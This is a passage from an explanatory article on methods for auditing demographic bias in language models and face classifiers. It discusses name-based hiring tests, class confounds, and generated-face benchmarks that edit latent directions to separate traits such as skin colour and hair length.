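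In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested what their names conveyed. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived class also varied with race, so the researchers treat any difference in scores as a response to everything a name conveys. In four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, scores differed between groups more consistently than chance would explain. All four involved hiring, and in each, names suggesting a white man received the lowest scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

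With five names per group, one unusual name can affect the results. In one hiring test, removing the name Allison Schroeder changed the average spread of scores by 3.29 points, though the model was not one of those that produced the four significant results.

An earlier draft of the paper had reported much larger disparities. The range of scores across six groups was 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, which looked like bias, but chance alone gives a ratio of about 2.25. If scores vary randomly and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range of six scores is 2.53σ and the expected absolute difference between two is 1.13σ.

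### Whether another list of names would change the verdict

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared three lists of 200 names that hardly overlapped. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice and measured how each list changed the answers compared with requests that gave no name. The changes were almost the same for all three lists, with a correlation of about 0.99.

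However, the correlation between the answers for Black and white names was also about 0.99. Since this measure is hardly affected by race, it can't show whether two lists would produce the same racial gap. The lists may also share a class bias, since all three contained the 50 names most strongly associated with each group.

The choice between a name and some other signal mattered much more. Rewriting a request in African American English changed the answers, but these changes correlated only about 0.49 with those produced by the other signals. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

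None of these studies repeated a hiring test with names matched for class, so it is unclear how much such matching would change the result. Names can also differ in popularity and in the age they suggest, and *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models leaned towards popular names and names associated with older people. However, an association doesn't prove that a decision is biased. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a model may link a surname to an elite university without favouring applicants who have that surname.

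### The people who bear the names

Names matched for class also may not represent the people who have them. In the invented callback rates above, matching gives Jabari the same weight as DaQuan. If 70% of the applicants with distinctively Black names and 30% of those with the white names came from less educated families, the average callback rates would be 6.6% and 9.4%, so these applicants would face a gap of 2.8 points. The gap is two points in the matched test and four in the test with the most recognisable names.

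The two-point figure is better for testing whether race alone affects the decision. But it understates the difference between the groups in practice, because an applicant called DaQuan loses the job whether the employer disliked his race or the background his name suggested.

Most Black Americans are missing from both tests. According to Gaddis, only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Many of the others had names such as Anthony or Ashley. An employer can't infer their race from a first name like these, though an address or a club membership might reveal it.

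A longer list reduces the influence of any one name, but the source can still skew the list. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names from a pool based partly on mortgage records. Mortgage applicants are probably better off than average, so such a list may underrepresent names common among poorer people.

### Moving a face in one direction

Generated faces have a similar problem. LIMI's image test changed a face's apparent gender by moving its latent vector in one direction, and a tester can change skin colour or hair length in the same way. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues found that such directions overlap, so moving faces towards shorter hair also made them more masculine.

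To find the direction in latent space for each trait, the researchers generated 5,000 faces and paid people to rate them for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake the image looked. For each trait, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent vector. The model gives the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest.

They then made the directions independent. Let h be the direction for hair length and g the one for gender, each with length 1. With only these two traits, the corrected hair direction is

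h′ = h − (h·g)g

Suppose the hair-length direction is h = (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction is g = (1, 0). Moving a face one unit along h raises its predicted gender score by 0.6. Subtracting the overlap with g gives h′ = (0, 0.8), which leaves the gender score unchanged. To lengthen the hair as much as before, the face has to move 1.25 units in the new direction. With more traits, the correction removes the overlap with all the other directions.

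Balakrishnan and colleagues used the corrected directions to make 1,000 sets of eight faces, with each set covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these images too, because the network did not always produce the intended traits. In one image meant to show a woman, for example, raters saw a man, and the researchers used the raters' judgement. The researchers also removed images that looked fake or whose gender, skin colour or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000.

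The final repair was statistical. Let p be the probability that the classifier makes a mistake, and let each x record whether an image has some feature, such as dark skin or a beard. They fitted

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The coefficient for dark skin then estimates its effect among faces with the same recorded hair, age and other features. The ratings took about ten hours to collect. At 1.2 cents each, 520,000 ratings would have cost about $6,000.

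### Different results from photographs

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two neural networks that classify faces as male or female. They first used a set of photographs modelled on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa. Both networks made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, as three commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on the error rate, but gender, age, hair length, facial hair and makeup all affected it. The networks misclassified women with short hair more often than women with long hair.

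The photographs contained almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so a comparison by skin colour was partly a comparison by hair length. A developer who relied on the photographs might add more pictures of dark-skinned women to the training data, when the results from the generated faces would instead support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

The result for skin colour is less secure than it looks, because the network tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. A classifier might use the earrings to classify her as a woman, which would hide a higher error rate for dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings, so neither the corrected directions nor the statistical adjustment accounted for them. The network also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably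 explains why long hair did not seem to make the classifiers misclassify men.

Relying on human raters may hide other errors. A generated face has no real gender, so the test treats the gender most raters see as correct. If raters and classifiers both mistake a short-haired woman for a man, the test records no error.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended this approach to systems that decide whether two images show the same person. It used 48,000 pairs of generated images and 555,000 human judgements, some of them about whether a pair showed one person or two. These judgements are necessary because an edit that changes who a face appears to show also changes the correct answer.

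Newer image-editing models can alter a real photograph from a written instruction, such as a request for darker skin. The tester has no direction to correct in these models, so human checks become more important. Asking people to list every difference they notice between the two images might reveal the earrings that a fixed questionnaire missed. As with rewritten loan applications, the tester also needs a control edit that doesn't change the person's identity.

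### Holding hair constant

An edit that changes only the intended trait may still miss discrimination that occurs through a related trait. Suppose a classifier makes mistakes on 5% of women with long hair and 20% of women with short hair, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women who use it and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, it fails for 17% of the dark-skinned women and 6.5% of the light-skinned women. A test that changes only skin colour finds no difference, although the classifier fails more than twice as often for dark-skinned women.

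Clothing and hairstyles raise the same problem in hiring. An employer who rejects applicants with braids may treat a Black woman and a white woman with braids identically and still reject many more Black women. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that adjusting for a feature that the protected attribute influences can "explain away" the attribute's effect.

### Varying each trait in turn

A tester can reply that choosing one comparison is unnecessary. With every combination of skin colour and hair length, the tester can measure the effect of each trait and then estimate the disparity in a real population. In the example above, short hair adds 15 percentage points to the error rate and is 70 points more common among the dark-skinned women, so the expected gap is 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 points, which is the difference between 17% and 6.5%. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose using their measurements to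 predict both the effect of changing one trait and the disparity in a particular population.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for gender in a hiring study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

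The researchers then tested the two kinds of change separately, using 300 résumés and four of the models. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. The descriptions associated with men raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

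So the full comparison overstated the effect of gender alone, but a test that changed only the names would have missed the effect of the wording. It is unclear how much of that wording effect real women face, because a language model wrote the descriptions and no human raters validated them.

Keita and colleagues did not separate the signals of race in the same way. They wrote a different sentence about affiliations for each racial group, and the one for white applicants mentioned a university alumni network, which may also suggest class. When asked to identify the racial group, four models recognised the white versions as white only 8% of the time and usually answered that they couldn't tell. The comparisons by race may therefore have been between applicants with a clear racial identity and applicants without one.

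Varying traits separately becomes harder as their number grows. Eight traits with two values each have 256 combinations, and if the traits interact, as age and gender did in the face classifiers, their separate effects can't be added together. Traits are even harder to separate in names, because changing the class a name suggests may also change how clearly it conveys race. Critics of causal models also argue that race consists partly of its social correlates. If so, separate tests can measure how a system responds to each signal, but their results can't be combined to give the effect of race.
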